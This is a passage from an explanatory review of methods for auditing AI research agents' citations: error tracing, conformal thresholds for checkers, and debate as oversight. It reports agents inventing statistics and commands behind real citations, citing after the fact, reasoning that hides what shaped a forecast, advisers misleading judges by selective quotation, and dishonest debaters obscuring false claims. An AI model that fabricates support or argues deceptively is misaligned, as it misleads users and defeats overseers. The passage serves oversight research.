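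OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer generations of these models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, so the percentages describe older products. But the problem has already lasted through several generations. *Autonomous Research Agents (2026)* describes a 2023 audit of AI search engines by Nelson Liu and colleagues, in which citations fully supported only about half of the sentences.

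### Finding the agent that made the mistake

An audit of the finished report shows that a claim lacks support, but a developer also needs to know where the support disappeared. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, test each agent's output against the inputs that agent received. They assume the inputs are correct, so an agent is not blamed for an error it inherited. For each sentence, an AI judge works through these steps:

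1. It looks for passages in the inputs that support the sentence. If they do not support all of it, the error is a hallucination.
2. It removes any passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
3. It looks at the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is an uncited output. If there are some but they do not cover the passages needed, the error is insufficient citations.

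The method traces an error in the final report by first checking the agent that wrote the report. If that agent passes, the method checks the agent that supplied the supporting passage, and continues until an agent fails or the method reaches an original source.

One error the team traced this way began with a search tool's summary of articles about a new US Space Force office. The summary included a commitment to share tracking data through joint databases, which none of the articles mentioned. A researcher agent accurately repeated the summary's claim and attached links to the articles. The orchestrator then accurately repeated the researcher's claim in the report, with links to three real articles.

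One researcher agent invented a procedure for scheduling computing capacity on Google's cloud service, including commands that do not exist, and cited the official documentation as its source. The orchestrator reduced the procedure to a vague sentence about "scheduled bounds", which made the invention harder to spot.

The team applied the method to three leading open-source systems on 20 questions. These are the results for one of them, Nvidia's AI-Q:

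| Part of AI-Q | Sampled outputs with a mistake | Share of errors in final reports |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Search summary of several pages | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| Excerpt from one page | 3.8% | None reported |

The researcher made mistakes more than twice as often as the orchestrator but received far less of the blame. One reason is that the orchestrator leaves out much of what the researcher writes. The method also stops at the first failing agent it finds, so if a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, only the orchestrator is blamed. The last column therefore understates errors by earlier agents.

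About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were hallucinations, and most of the others were citation errors. In one citation error, the orchestrator correctly paraphrased Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders but dropped the link. Another system, MS-Agent, sometimes cited the ID numbers of its own internal notes, which readers cannot open.

In the third system, TrajectoryKit, 95% of the final errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and cited a source that did not contain it. Only 7.1% of the sentences that needed a citation had one that supported them, compared with 58.7% for AI-Q. Yet TrajectoryKit's score for overall report quality was close to MS-Agent's, so a good quality score is weak evidence that a report's citations support its claims.

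To measure the method's accuracy, people labelled 50 sentences from AI-Q. The method gave the same label as the people for 76% of them. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.62 between the method and the people, and 0.71 between two people. The method also chose the same supporting passages in 75% of the relevant cases. Nobody measured its accuracy on the other two systems.

Hirsch and colleagues used the results to try two simple fixes on AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator excerpts from the sources instead of the researcher's notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. On 50 questions, each fix raised the share of sentences with adequate citations from 64.5% to about 70%, without lowering report quality. The standard errors are three to four points, so some of the gain may be due to chance.

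### VeriTrail

*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) also works backwards through a system's intermediate texts. For each claim in the final output, a language model selects relevant sentences by number from the texts that fed directly into that output. Software discards any number that does not match a real sentence, so the model cannot invent evidence. The model then labels the claim "fully supported", "not fully supported" or "inconclusive".

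If the method finds support for the claim, it next checks the inputs of the texts that supplied the evidence. Otherwise, it checks the inputs of every text it has just searched, in case it overlooked something. It stops when it reaches the sources, or earlier after a set number of "not fully supported" verdicts in a row.

Microsoft's *VeriTrail*, a blog post about the method, gives an example in which an answer claimed that US legislators had tried to address the high cost of diabetes supplies. VeriTrail traced the claim through three intermediate texts to a news quotation about a North Carolina bill to cap insulin prices, and rated the claim fully supported. A stricter reader might object that one state's insulin bill is narrower than the claim, but the trail at least lets readers compare the two.

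In a second example, an intermediate text said that problems with electric-vehicle batteries "may" contribute to slow car sales. The final answer dropped the "may" and placed the slow sales in China. VeriTrail rejected the claim and traced the error to the last writing step.

The team tested VeriTrail on 734 claims from summaries of 22 novels and 560 claims from answers based on 1,479 news articles. The table converts the results to catch rates and false-alarm rates. One comparison method finds the 15 source passages most similar to the claim and judges the claim from those. The other gives all the source text to a model that accepts very long inputs.

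| Method | Novels: catch rate | Novels: false-alarm rate | News: catch rate | News: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stops after one negative verdict | 86.5% | 17.2% | 89.8% | 23.8% |
| VeriTrail, stops after three in a row | 70.8% | 3.6% | 55.9% | 3.3% |
| Similar passages | 69.8% | 16.7% | 57.5% | 9.5% |
| All sources at once, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 31.2% | 9.7% | 70.1% | 54.9% |

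Stopping after one negative verdict catches more errors, but on the novels only 44% of the flagged claims lacked support. Waiting for three negative verdicts raises that share to 76% but misses more errors. An auditor with time to review every flag should prefer stopping after one. The models in this test, GPT-4o for VeriTrail and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now several generations old.

The rates measure whether VeriTrail finds unsupported claims, but not whether it correctly identifies the stage where they arose, because the team did not compare the stages it identified with human labels. Different versions of the method identified similar stages overall, but they could be making the same mistakes.

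Both tracing methods need a record of the intermediate texts. Hirsch and colleagues had to add their own logging to the systems they tested. Someone who has only the finished report can check its citations but cannot trace its errors this way.

### Support that did not produce the answer

A trail from a claim back to a source shows how the claim could have come from the source, but the model may have added the citation afterwards, as in the experiment by Wallat and colleagues.

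Training agents to search better does not seem to reduce after-the-fact citation. Khan and Bhuyan compared three search agents with the models they were built from. Developers had trained the agents with reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers, and none of the rewards depended on whether a cited passage had produced the sentence citing it. In the reported comparisons, the rate of after-the-fact citation changed by between −1.6 and +4.3 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant.

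Researchers with access to a model's internals can look directly for the cause of an unsupported citation. *How Do LLMs Cite? (2026)* uses activation patching, which replaces some of a model's internal signals to find which components affect its citations. An outside auditor usually cannot do this, but can remove a source, ask the question again and see whether the answer changes.

Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, built this test into a question-answering system. After removing each source in turn, they calculate:

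influence = 0.8 × (change in the answer's words) + 0.2 × (change in the citations)

Each change runs from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. Depending on whether the influence reaches a threshold, a source gets one of four labels:

| | Influence at or above threshold | Influence below threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| Not cited | Uncited but influential | Low influence |

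In the one worked example, the question is whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The system correctly answered that both were American and cited the right two of the ten documents it had retrieved. The removal test classified one cited document as used, the other as a hallucinated citation, and seven uncited documents as influential.

This is weak evidence that uncited documents shaped the answer. The average influence across the ten documents was 0.97, so removing almost any of them changed nearly all the wording. Faizan and Alharthi do not report whether the answer ever changed from "yes". With an average that high, even the supposedly hallucinated citation must have scored at least about 0.65. It was labeled hallucinated because the threshold depends on the median score, which was even higher.

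The removal test also used a small model with three billion parameters and has not been run at scale. Faizan and Alharthi switched it off when they evaluated the rest of their system on 7,405 questions, because a question with ten sources has to be answered eleven times.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say (2026)* reports a more convincing removal test on a model that forecasts events from news articles. The model outputs a probability, so a change is easier to interpret than a change in wording. Across 354 questions, the researchers removed one article at a time, 1,303 times in all. They also ran the same prompt again to measure how much the stated reasoning normally varied. Removing an article moved the forecast by more than five percentage points in 460 cases. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning did not change beyond its normal variation, so a reader of the reasoning would not have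 known that the article mattered.

Removing one source at a time can miss sources the model relied on. If two articles report the same fact, the model can rely on either, so removing one may not change the answer. An auditor can reduce this problem by removing similar sources together.

### Claims that need several sources

Metropolitansky and Larson give an example of a claim that three texts support only when taken together. The claim is that a company bought two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare. One text mentions the first purchase, another mentions the second, and a third describes the healthcare strategy.

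DeepTRACE and *Cited but Not Verified* judge each source separately, so they can wrongly count a claim as unsupported when its evidence is split across several sources. Hirsch and colleagues avoid this by judging the selected passages together. Even then, a checker may fail to gather all the evidence. VeriTrail rejected a correct claim that a novel connects the stories of three women, because the connections were spread across the book.

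A checker that combines sources must not add a link that none of them contains. If one article says that a company opened a factory in 2024 and another says that the company's emissions fell that year, together they do not support a claim that the factory reduced emissions. *CompareDR (2026)* sensibly allows its AI judge to accept joint support but forbids it to infer missing premises. A source that supports only one part of a claim counts as partial support. The judge must also keep every date, scale and condition, which would catch the missing age group in the drug example.

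When an agent writes a paper about its own experiments, even finding the right source is difficult. *Beyond fabrication (2026)* describes checking numbers against thousands of machine-written result entries. The same value may appear in many entries for different quantities, so finding a number in the results does not show that the agent's paper describes it correctly.

### Claims that something is absent

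A claim that something has not been done, such as "no trial has tested this drug in children", may have no passage to cite. A page about trials in adults does not support it. VeriTrail labels a claim "not fully supported" whenever it finds no relevant sentences, so it will flag many claims like this even when they are true.

The best support for a claim that no trial exists is a recent systematic review that looked for such trials and reports finding none. Without such a review, the agent should say only that it found no trial, and give the databases, search terms and date so that an auditor can repeat the search. If the claim is that something is missing from a fixed set of documents, such as a contract and its appendices, a checker can read the whole set.

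### Sources that disagree

When sources conflict, an agent can cite one that supports its claim and ignore the others, and checking that citation will not reveal the omission. DeepTRACE's measure of one-sided answers addresses part of this problem. The five research agents gave one-sided answers to between 55% and 95% of debate questions, and GPT-5's agent tended to favour whichever side the question implied.

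*DRNOISE (2026)* tested how much harm one bad source can do. The researchers left all the accurate records in place and added an ordinary-looking document that directly stated a different answer. Accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points for the four models that had done well without the added document. The agents often took the document's answer instead of working one out from the records.

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents (2026)* uses an AI judge to decide whether the retrieved sources conflict and whether the agent acknowledged the conflict. Different dates or opposite conclusions count as a conflict, but differences in detail or phrasing do not. *CompareDR* adds that results obtained under different conditions need not contradict each other. For example, a drug could show a 20% reduction after three months and no difference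 after a year.

Agents can also be told to report disagreement. *ConflictScore (2026)* includes a prompt that instructs a model to acknowledge conflicting views, hedge where the evidence varies and attribute information to particular documents. Attribution helps an auditor most, because a phrase like "some sources suggest" doesn't show which sources to open.

Even an agent that reports its sources accurately may have chosen poor ones. *Wiki Live Challenge (2026)* compared agents' reports with their cited sources and with high-quality Wikipedia articles. A system built on GPT-4.1 contradicted its sources least often, in 2.9% of statements, but contradicted Wikipedia most often, in 24.7%.

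## Flagging unsupported citations with a guaranteed catch rate

The results of a citation audit depend on which checker is used to test whether each source supports its claim. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five checkers on the same AI-written answers to scientific questions. The share of citations rated unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%.

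Four open models wrote the answers, some on their own and some inside OpenScholar or PaperQA2, two systems that answer questions from the scientific literature. The team measured the checkers' accuracy on 208 claims with gold labels from the SciFact dataset. Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) built SciFact in *Fact or Fiction*. Annotators rewrote citation sentences from biomedical papers as short claims, and other annotators then judged whether the cited abstract supported each claim. An expert also reversed the meaning of some claims so that the abstract would contradict them.

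| Checker | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to judge citations | 54% | 10% |
| OpenScholar's own citation judge | 92% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 54% |
| RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating AI answers | 96% | 70% |
| DeBERTa-NLI, a small model trained to tell whether one text implies another | 97% | 75% |

Goo and colleagues conclude that the strict checkers flag a high share of citations partly because they reject sound ones. That is probably right, but the false-alarm rates in the table can't apply to the agents' citations. DeBERTa-NLI rejected 75% of the supported claims in SciFact but flagged only about 18% of all the agents' citations, so the agents' citations must have been much easier to confirm.

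If the checkers differed only in strictness, a lenient checker would flag a subset of what a strict one flags. The team compared three of them on 300 of the agents' citations, and the published percentages imply these counts:

| Pair of checkers | Flagged by the first | Flagged by the second | Flagged by both | Agreement on flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B and GPT-4o | 13 | 20 | 5 | 0.30 |
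| AttrScore-3B and DeBERTa-NLI | 13 | 53 | 9 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o and DeBERTa-NLI | 20 | 53 | 11 | 0.30 |

The last column is twice the number of citations that both checkers flagged, divided by the sum of their flag counts. AttrScore-3B flagged 13 citations, fewer than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o passed eight of those 13. The checkers therefore differ in which citations they flag as well as how many. Nobody labelled these 300 citations by hand, so nobody knows which flags were right, and a majority vote among the checkers wouldn't settle it.

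### Choosing a threshold

Instead of looking for a better checker, Goo and colleagues take an imperfect one and choose its threshold by conformal calibration. This is a general statistical method, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain from the beginning. For citations it has four steps:

1. Collect n citations that people have judged unsupported.
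2. Have the checker give each one a support score from 0 to 1. A low score means the checker sees little support.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the k-th lowest as the threshold, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here α is the tolerance, the share of unsupported citations that the auditor is willing to miss.
4. Flag every new citation whose score is at or below the threshold.

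With 199 unsupported citations and a tolerance of 10%, k = 200 × 0.9 = 180. If the 180th lowest score is 0.42, the auditor flags a new citation that scores 0.30 and passes one that scores 0.70.

If a new unsupported citation comes from the same kind of material as the 199, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. 180 of those places are at or below the threshold, so the chance of a flag is 180/200, or 90%. Ties can only raise that chance. The argument holds even if the checker is inaccurate, but it requires the new citation to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that nothing about their scores depends on which one came last.

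Nie and colleagues used the same method to set OSVerify's threshold, but they calibrated it on 100 sound Putnam solutions, so it limits the false-alarm rate instead of guaranteeing a catch rate.

The extra 1 in the formula matters when n is small. With 25 unsupported citations, the formula sets the threshold at the 24th lowest score, which caught 92% of new unsupported citations in the team's tests. A threshold at the ordinary 90th percentile of the 25 scores caught only 85%. With fewer than nine citations, k is larger than n, and an auditor can guarantee a 90% catch rate only by flagging everything.

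### What the 90% refers to

The guaranteed catch rate is an average over all the calibration sets an auditor might draw. Angelopoulos and Bates give a formula for how the true rate varies between sets. With 199 calibration citations, it follows a Beta(180, 20) distribution, so it usually lies between 86% and 94% and falls below 90% for about 47% of sets. An auditor who wants 95% confidence that a particular threshold catches at least 90% of unsupported citations should use the 187th lowest score instead of the 180th.

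The guaranteed catch rate is also an average over kinds of citation. Suppose 90% of unsupported citations point to an irrelevant page and the other 10% misreport a relevant one. A checker that catches all of the first kind and none of the second has a catch rate of 90%, but it misses the errors that a reader is least likely to notice. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest calibrating separately for each group. That works for groups an auditor can identify in advance, such as subjects or agents, but an auditor can't know beforehand which unsupported citations will be the subtle ones.

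A guaranteed catch rate doesn't limit how many unsupported citations remain. At a 90% catch rate, about two remain in a report that started with 20, and about 20 in one that started with 200. *CiteGuard* uses conformal calibration to limit the share of unsupported claims among the claims an answer keeps. With the limit set at 10%, that share fell from around 30% to below 10% on two test sets, and the answers kept 86% to 92% of their supported claims. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, studied the stricter guarantee that, with a chosen probability, every claim left in an answer is true. Strict settings can meet this guarantee by removing every claim, leaving an empty answer.

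### How much the reviewer must read

Even a useless checker would meet the guarantee. If it assigned scores at random, the threshold would catch 90% of unsupported citations by flagging 90% of all citations. In a report with 1,000 citations, the reviewer would have to check 900.

Goo and colleagues chose AttrScore-3B because it runs on local hardware and, on SciFact, ranked supported claims above unsupported ones about as well as GPT-4o did. Chen and colleagues found that small checkers matched or beat language models prompted to give scores, and used less than a hundredth of the computing power. These results don't show how a leading model of late 2026 would compare.

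Goo's team calibrated the thresholds on *QASA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a set of questions about AI research papers. For each question, people had marked the paragraphs that helped to answer it, and Goo's team used other paragraphs from the same paper as unsupported citations. On QASA items held back from calibration, thresholds set to catch 90%, 94% and 98% of unsupported citations caught almost exactly those shares.

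The 90% threshold flagged 3.3% of the citations from OpenScholar and 6.1% of those from PaperQA2. Rates for individual models within these systems ranged from 1.2% to 9.5%. At the overall rates, the reviewer of a report with 1,000 citations would read about 33 to 61 of them. Annotators in another study, by Seo and colleagues, took about four minutes per difficult citation. At that pace, the review would take roughly two to four hours.

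If the guarantee holds, the 33 flagged citations include at least 90% of the unsupported ones, so at most about 37 citations can be unsupported.

Before sending a flagged citation to a person, the system looks for a better source among the passages the agent already had. A simple word-matching program proposes a passage, and the checker tests whether it supports the claim. For example, one answer claimed that certain attacks reveal leaks of sensitive information, but the passage it cited said only that a model's training data might be sensitive. The program found a passage about the attacks, and the system moved the citation there. Most flagged claims had no better source available. The guarantee covers flagging but not these repairs, so a reviewer should also see the moved citations.

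### When the new citations are harder

The reading load is low because the calibration examples are easy. They use random paragraphs from elsewhere in a paper, which are often about something else, whereas the passage cited in a real miscitation tends to be on the right topic. For example, one agent's answer claimed that fine-tuned models may need further alignment training and cited a passage that only compared fine-tuning with retrieval.

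To see how much this matters, the team applied the QASA thresholds to 71 SciFact claims that the cited abstract contradicts.

| Calibrated on | Target catch rate | Threshold | Caught in QASA | Caught in SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QASA | 90% | 0.42 | 90% | 37% |
| QASA | 94% | 0.47 | 94% | 44% |
| QASA | 98% | 0.63 | 98% | 61% |
| SciFact | 90% | 0.83 | at least 98% | 90% |

The threshold meant to catch 90% of unsupported pairs caught 37%. Unsupported pairs had an average score of 0.20 in QASA and 0.50 in SciFact, which is almost as high as the 0.54 average for *supported* pairs in QASA. The AttrScore paper, *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023), had noted that such checkers overlook numbers and contextual cues. *AttributionBench* (2024) likewise attributes many errors to insensitivity to fine details, which are what distinguish a misreported source from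 a correctly reported one.

Calibrating on the SciFact claims restores the 90% catch rate, but it raises the threshold to 0.83, and the system then flags about 46% of the agents' citations. The reviewer of 1,000 citations now has to read 460, which takes about 31 hours. If 50 of the 1,000 were unsupported, the 460 would include 45 of them and 415 false alarms. The same checker separates supported from unsupported citations much less well when the citations are this hard.

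Goo and colleagues regard contradicted claims as close to the hardest case and expect the real catch rate to be between 37% and 90%. But a citation can also fail because the agent dropped one condition, such as the age group in the drug example. These errors may be as hard to catch as contradicted claims, and neither calibration set focused on them.

A change of subject can also break the guarantee in other uses of the method. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) describes a system that keeps the opening steps of a model's reasoning and is meant to have errors in at most 5% of what it keeps. When the system was calibrated on arithmetic and tested on a set of school word problems, the error rate was 14.8%. When the two were swapped, it was 5.1%. A shift therefore doesn't always do harm, but an auditor can't count on that.

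A new agent may also cite whole articles instead of paragraphs. AttrScore-3B scores a passage in overlapping windows of 600 characters, and the system keeps the highest score, so a longer passage gives an unsupported claim more chances to score well by accident. The old threshold would then probably catch fewer unsupported claims. Developers could make this worse by training an agent to get high scores from the checker, since the remaining errors would be the ones the checker scores highly.

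*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes giving more weight to calibration examples whose prompts resemble the new ones. This improved reliability on a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. The method seems less suited to the problem here, because an easy and a hard miscitation can be about the same topic. Weighting also can't make up for a calibration set that has no hard examples.

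The safer remedy is to recalibrate on the new agent's own citations. Goo and colleagues recommend labelling at least 200 *flagged* citations from the target system, but that calibration set excludes the unsupported citations that the old threshold missed. If the old threshold is 0.42, every flagged citation scores 0.42 or less, so the new threshold can't be any higher.

An auditor should instead label a random sample of all the agent's citations. This takes many labels when few citations are unsupported. If 5% are unsupported, finding 199 of them would take about 4,000 labels, and finding 25 would take about 500. With only 25, the guarantee would still hold on average, but the true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 82% to 99%.

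### Errors in the gold labels

The guarantee also assumes that the citations in the calibration set are all unsupported. If a few supported ones get in, they will probably score high and raise the threshold. The guaranteed catch rate still holds in that case, but the reviewer has more citations to check. In the example with 199 citations, if the 20 with the highest scores were actually supported, the threshold would be higher than the scores of all 179 unsupported ones.

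The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If labellers wrongly judge that a convincing citation is supported, they will leave it out of the calibration set. The threshold will then be too low, and the true catch rate will fall below the target without any warning.

QASA probably contains more of the first kind. Its annotators normally judged only ten software-selected paragraphs per question, so a useful paragraph outside those ten could count as unsupported. Experts who checked 100 answers found 87 well grounded in the paper. Lee and colleagues reclassified 244 of the 1,798 questions as unanswerable after submitting the QASA paper.

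SciFact's labels look cleaner. When Wadden and colleagues had 232 pairs labelled a second time, agreement was 0.75 after correcting for chance. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) found one ambiguous case among about 90 examples from SciFact. But across 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets, they judged 6.7% mislabelled and 9.1% ambiguous. Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous cases moved one specialized checker from second place to fifth among nine. They checked by hand only the examples where an AI model disagreed with the label, so they could have missed errors that the models shared.

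Labels for AI-written answers are less settled. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared trained human judges with GPT-4o on 6,742 citations, using the labels full, partial and no support. The judges and GPT-4o gave the same label 56% of the time. The judges found no support for 35% of the citations, while GPT-4o found none for 18%.

A second person judged a sample of the disagreements and agreed with the first person 31% of the time and with GPT-4o 51% of the time. These were disputed cases, so people would agree more often on ordinary ones. Some human judges overlooked support in the middle of a passage, while others marked claims as fully supported when the passage didn't mention them, perhaps because the judges already believed the claims.

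Agreement rose to 72% when people saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. This may have prevented careless mistakes, but it may also have led people to accept the model's errors. For a calibration set, it is safer to have people label the citations before they see any checker's result. They also need to decide beforehand whether partial support counts as unsupported. If it doesn't, the guarantee won't cover citations that support only part of a sentence.

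## Debate over a document the judge cannot read

An auditor who can't open a source, or has no time to finish it, can listen to two advisers who have read it argue for opposite answers, and then decide between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this kind of debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. It should work if telling a convincing lie is harder than exposing one.

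### Two experiments with hidden stories

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues tested the idea with human judges and debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Most participants were student debaters at New York University. A judge chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story without seeing the story, which was typically about 28,000 characters long. Two debaters who had read it each defended one answer. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

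In other sessions the judge questioned a single adviser, who had twice as much space. The researchers had this adviser defend the wrong answer half the time.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI models as the debaters and advisers and fixed the length at three rounds. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and the system kept the one a model rated most persuasive. In the main test, 21 people made 953 judgments on 47 questions. Roughly half of the judgments followed debates, and half followed sessions with a single adviser.

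The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

| Study | Debaters and advisers | Judges | Debate | Single adviser | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI | 76% | 54% | 48% |

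The first row covers 154 debates and 96 sessions with a single adviser, and the second covers 87 debates and 76 single-adviser sessions. Michael's team did not include a group of judges without help, but nearly all judges began their debates with close to 50% confidence in each answer. The 60% in the third row comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, so it is only roughly comparable with the other figures in that row.

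Debate did not help judges in 2023 when GPT-4 was the debater, partly because GPT-4 argued badly. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as human debaters did. It was also worse than people at persuading judges of a wrong answer. When GPT-4 defended the wrong answer with no opponent, judges still chose correctly 87% of the time, compared with 60% when a person did the same.

The single-adviser averages depend on how often the researchers made the adviser wrong. If a real adviser were right 95% of the time, a reader who always believed it would be more accurate than every judge in the table. How often judges catch wrong answers matters more to an auditor. Judges rejected 60% of the wrong answers from a human adviser and avoided the wrong answer in 84% of human debates.

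When Khan's team made the models more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people were unsure of an answer, AI models persuaded them of falsehoods as easily as of truths. People who were already confident of the truth were harder to mislead, but a judge who has not read the source rarely starts out confident.

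### Checked quotations

Without the story, a judge can't tell a real quotation from an invented one. In Khan's experiment, the models marked each quotation, and a program searched the story for its exact text, labelling the quotation "verified" if it found a match and "unverified" if it didn't. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations, but AI judges sometimes believed unverified ones.

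When the team removed the quotations and left only the arguments, AI judges became less accurate in both formats. The judges did best with quotations and no arguments, which is a point in favour of AI assistants that show evidence without arguing.

However, the program checks only that the words are in the story. Here is a made-up example of how a genuine quotation can mislead. The question is whether a scientist named Hale left a colony by choice or because its council forced her out. The story contains these two sentences, several pages apart:

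- "The council voted at dawn to banish Hale."
- "By noon the council had withdrawn the order and begged her to stay."

An adviser defending the wrong answer quotes the first sentence, and the program verifies it. If the adviser had written "The council banished Hale at dawn", the program would have marked it unverified. A judge with no other help might ask whether anything changed later. The adviser could reply with another sentence from the document, such as "Her ship left that evening."

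In a debate, the opponent quotes the second sentence, which the first debater left out, and the program verifies that quote too. The judge can then see that Hale left by choice.

Omissions of this kind caused most of the mistakes judges made with a single adviser. The judge failed to get the key evidence from the adviser in 52% of the wrong judgments in Michael's study and 74% in Khan's. Khan and colleagues point out that when an adviser offers no contrary evidence, the judge can't tell whether there is none or the adviser is hiding it.

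Debate fails when the opponent doesn't find the missing sentence. The debater with the right answer made poor use of the evidence in 46% of the wrong debate judgments in Michael's study and 67% of those in Khan's. In the human debates, judges saw an average of 3.5% of the story, so they depended heavily on what the debaters quoted.

In a quarter of the wrong judgments in human debates, the judge had made the mistake of stopping after one round, before either debater could answer the other. Requiring a second round would easily prevent this mistake.

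### When the judge can see everything

In the story experiments, an opponent could help just by quoting text the judge had not seen. Elasky and colleagues note that debate helps less when judges can read the passage, which suggests that part of its benefit comes from finding evidence. In their own 2026 experiments, the judge could see the whole task and the proposed answer.

The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. One model answered each task and defended its answer, and a second copy of the model acted as critic. The critic could agree with the answer, so no model had to argue for something it had judged false. A weaker model then decided whether the answer was correct.

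The table shows how much the judge's score improved when the judge heard the critic as well as the defence. The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

| Task | Debater and critic | Judge | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt |
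| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4, not significant |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2, not significant |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

In the three pairs that gained, the catch rate for incorrect answers rose by 7 to 10 points, while the false-alarm rate hardly changed. A second adviser defending the answer did not bring the same benefit on the programming problems, so the gain did not come just from giving the judge more to read.

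A critique helps only if the critic is better than the judge and the judge checks the critique. Neither condition held for the two critic-judge pairs that gained nothing, so the experiment can't show which matters more. For gpt-oss-20B, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of correct verdicts without a critic, and in 16% to 31% with one.

### Wider gaps in ability

In the story experiments, the debaters' main advantage was that they had the story. An AI adviser may also reason better than the auditor. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this by having models of different strengths debate questions about common misconceptions and judge the debates. More capable models were better judges but won no more often as debaters. This is encouraging because it suggests that a stronger debater does not necessarily fool a given judge more often.

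The team also estimated how often oversight would succeed if the supervised model scored 400 points higher than its overseer on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer. At that gap, people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for three other oversight games, including one that involved finding malicious code.

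At this gap, the estimate for debate is barely better than chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. It looks much better than it is when compared with the other games, which random players almost never win.

### Narrowing the dispute to one step

The judges in the story experiments weighed the whole exchange. The original proposal was stricter and had debaters narrow their disagreement until the judge had only one small claim to check.

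*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a debate over a large change to a computer program. A critic says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The code's author traces the calculation step by step, and the critic disputes a step that uses a software library. The author cites the library's documentation, but the critic replies that the program uses a different version of the library. The judge can settle the dispute by checking which version the program uses, without understanding the rest of the code.

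This kind of debate could suit long proofs well. Suppose a prover states what the first half of a 500-step proof establishes, and a critic says which half contains an error. They then divide that half the same way. After nine rounds, one step is left for the judge to check. A million-step proof would take 20 rounds. Methods that split proofs for automatic checking also make each check smaller, but they still have to check every part.

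An auditor without an opponent could check parts at random. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) analyse this approach in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, using the example of an AI system that claims a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule has to meet 100 requirements and breaks one, the organizer would have to check 95 of them to have a 95% chance of finding the problem.

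False alarms also add up over that many checks, as they do over the steps of a long proof. A critic who knows where the conflict is can point to it, so the organizer needs to check only that conflict.

The final step may still be hard to judge in isolation. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and others in which each judge saw one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined result was unreliable.

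### When nobody can find the false part

Narrowing also requires the critic to know which part is wrong. In 2020 Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater can keep the critic from knowing this by splitting a false claim into parts, none of which looks wrong. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it had arisen in experiments with human debaters.

A debater defending the false claim that 8,051 is prime could say that it has no divisor from 2 to 30, none from 31 to 60 and none from 61 to 89. A critic can soon discover that the last part is false, because 83 × 97 = 8,051.

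Suppose the number is the product of two primes, each hundreds of digits long. A quick test can show that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. Both debaters therefore know that one of the ranges contains a factor, but neither can work out which. If the dishonest debater makes ten ranges in each round, a critic who guesses has a one in 1,000 chance of choosing correctly three times in a row.

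### The prover–estimator protocol

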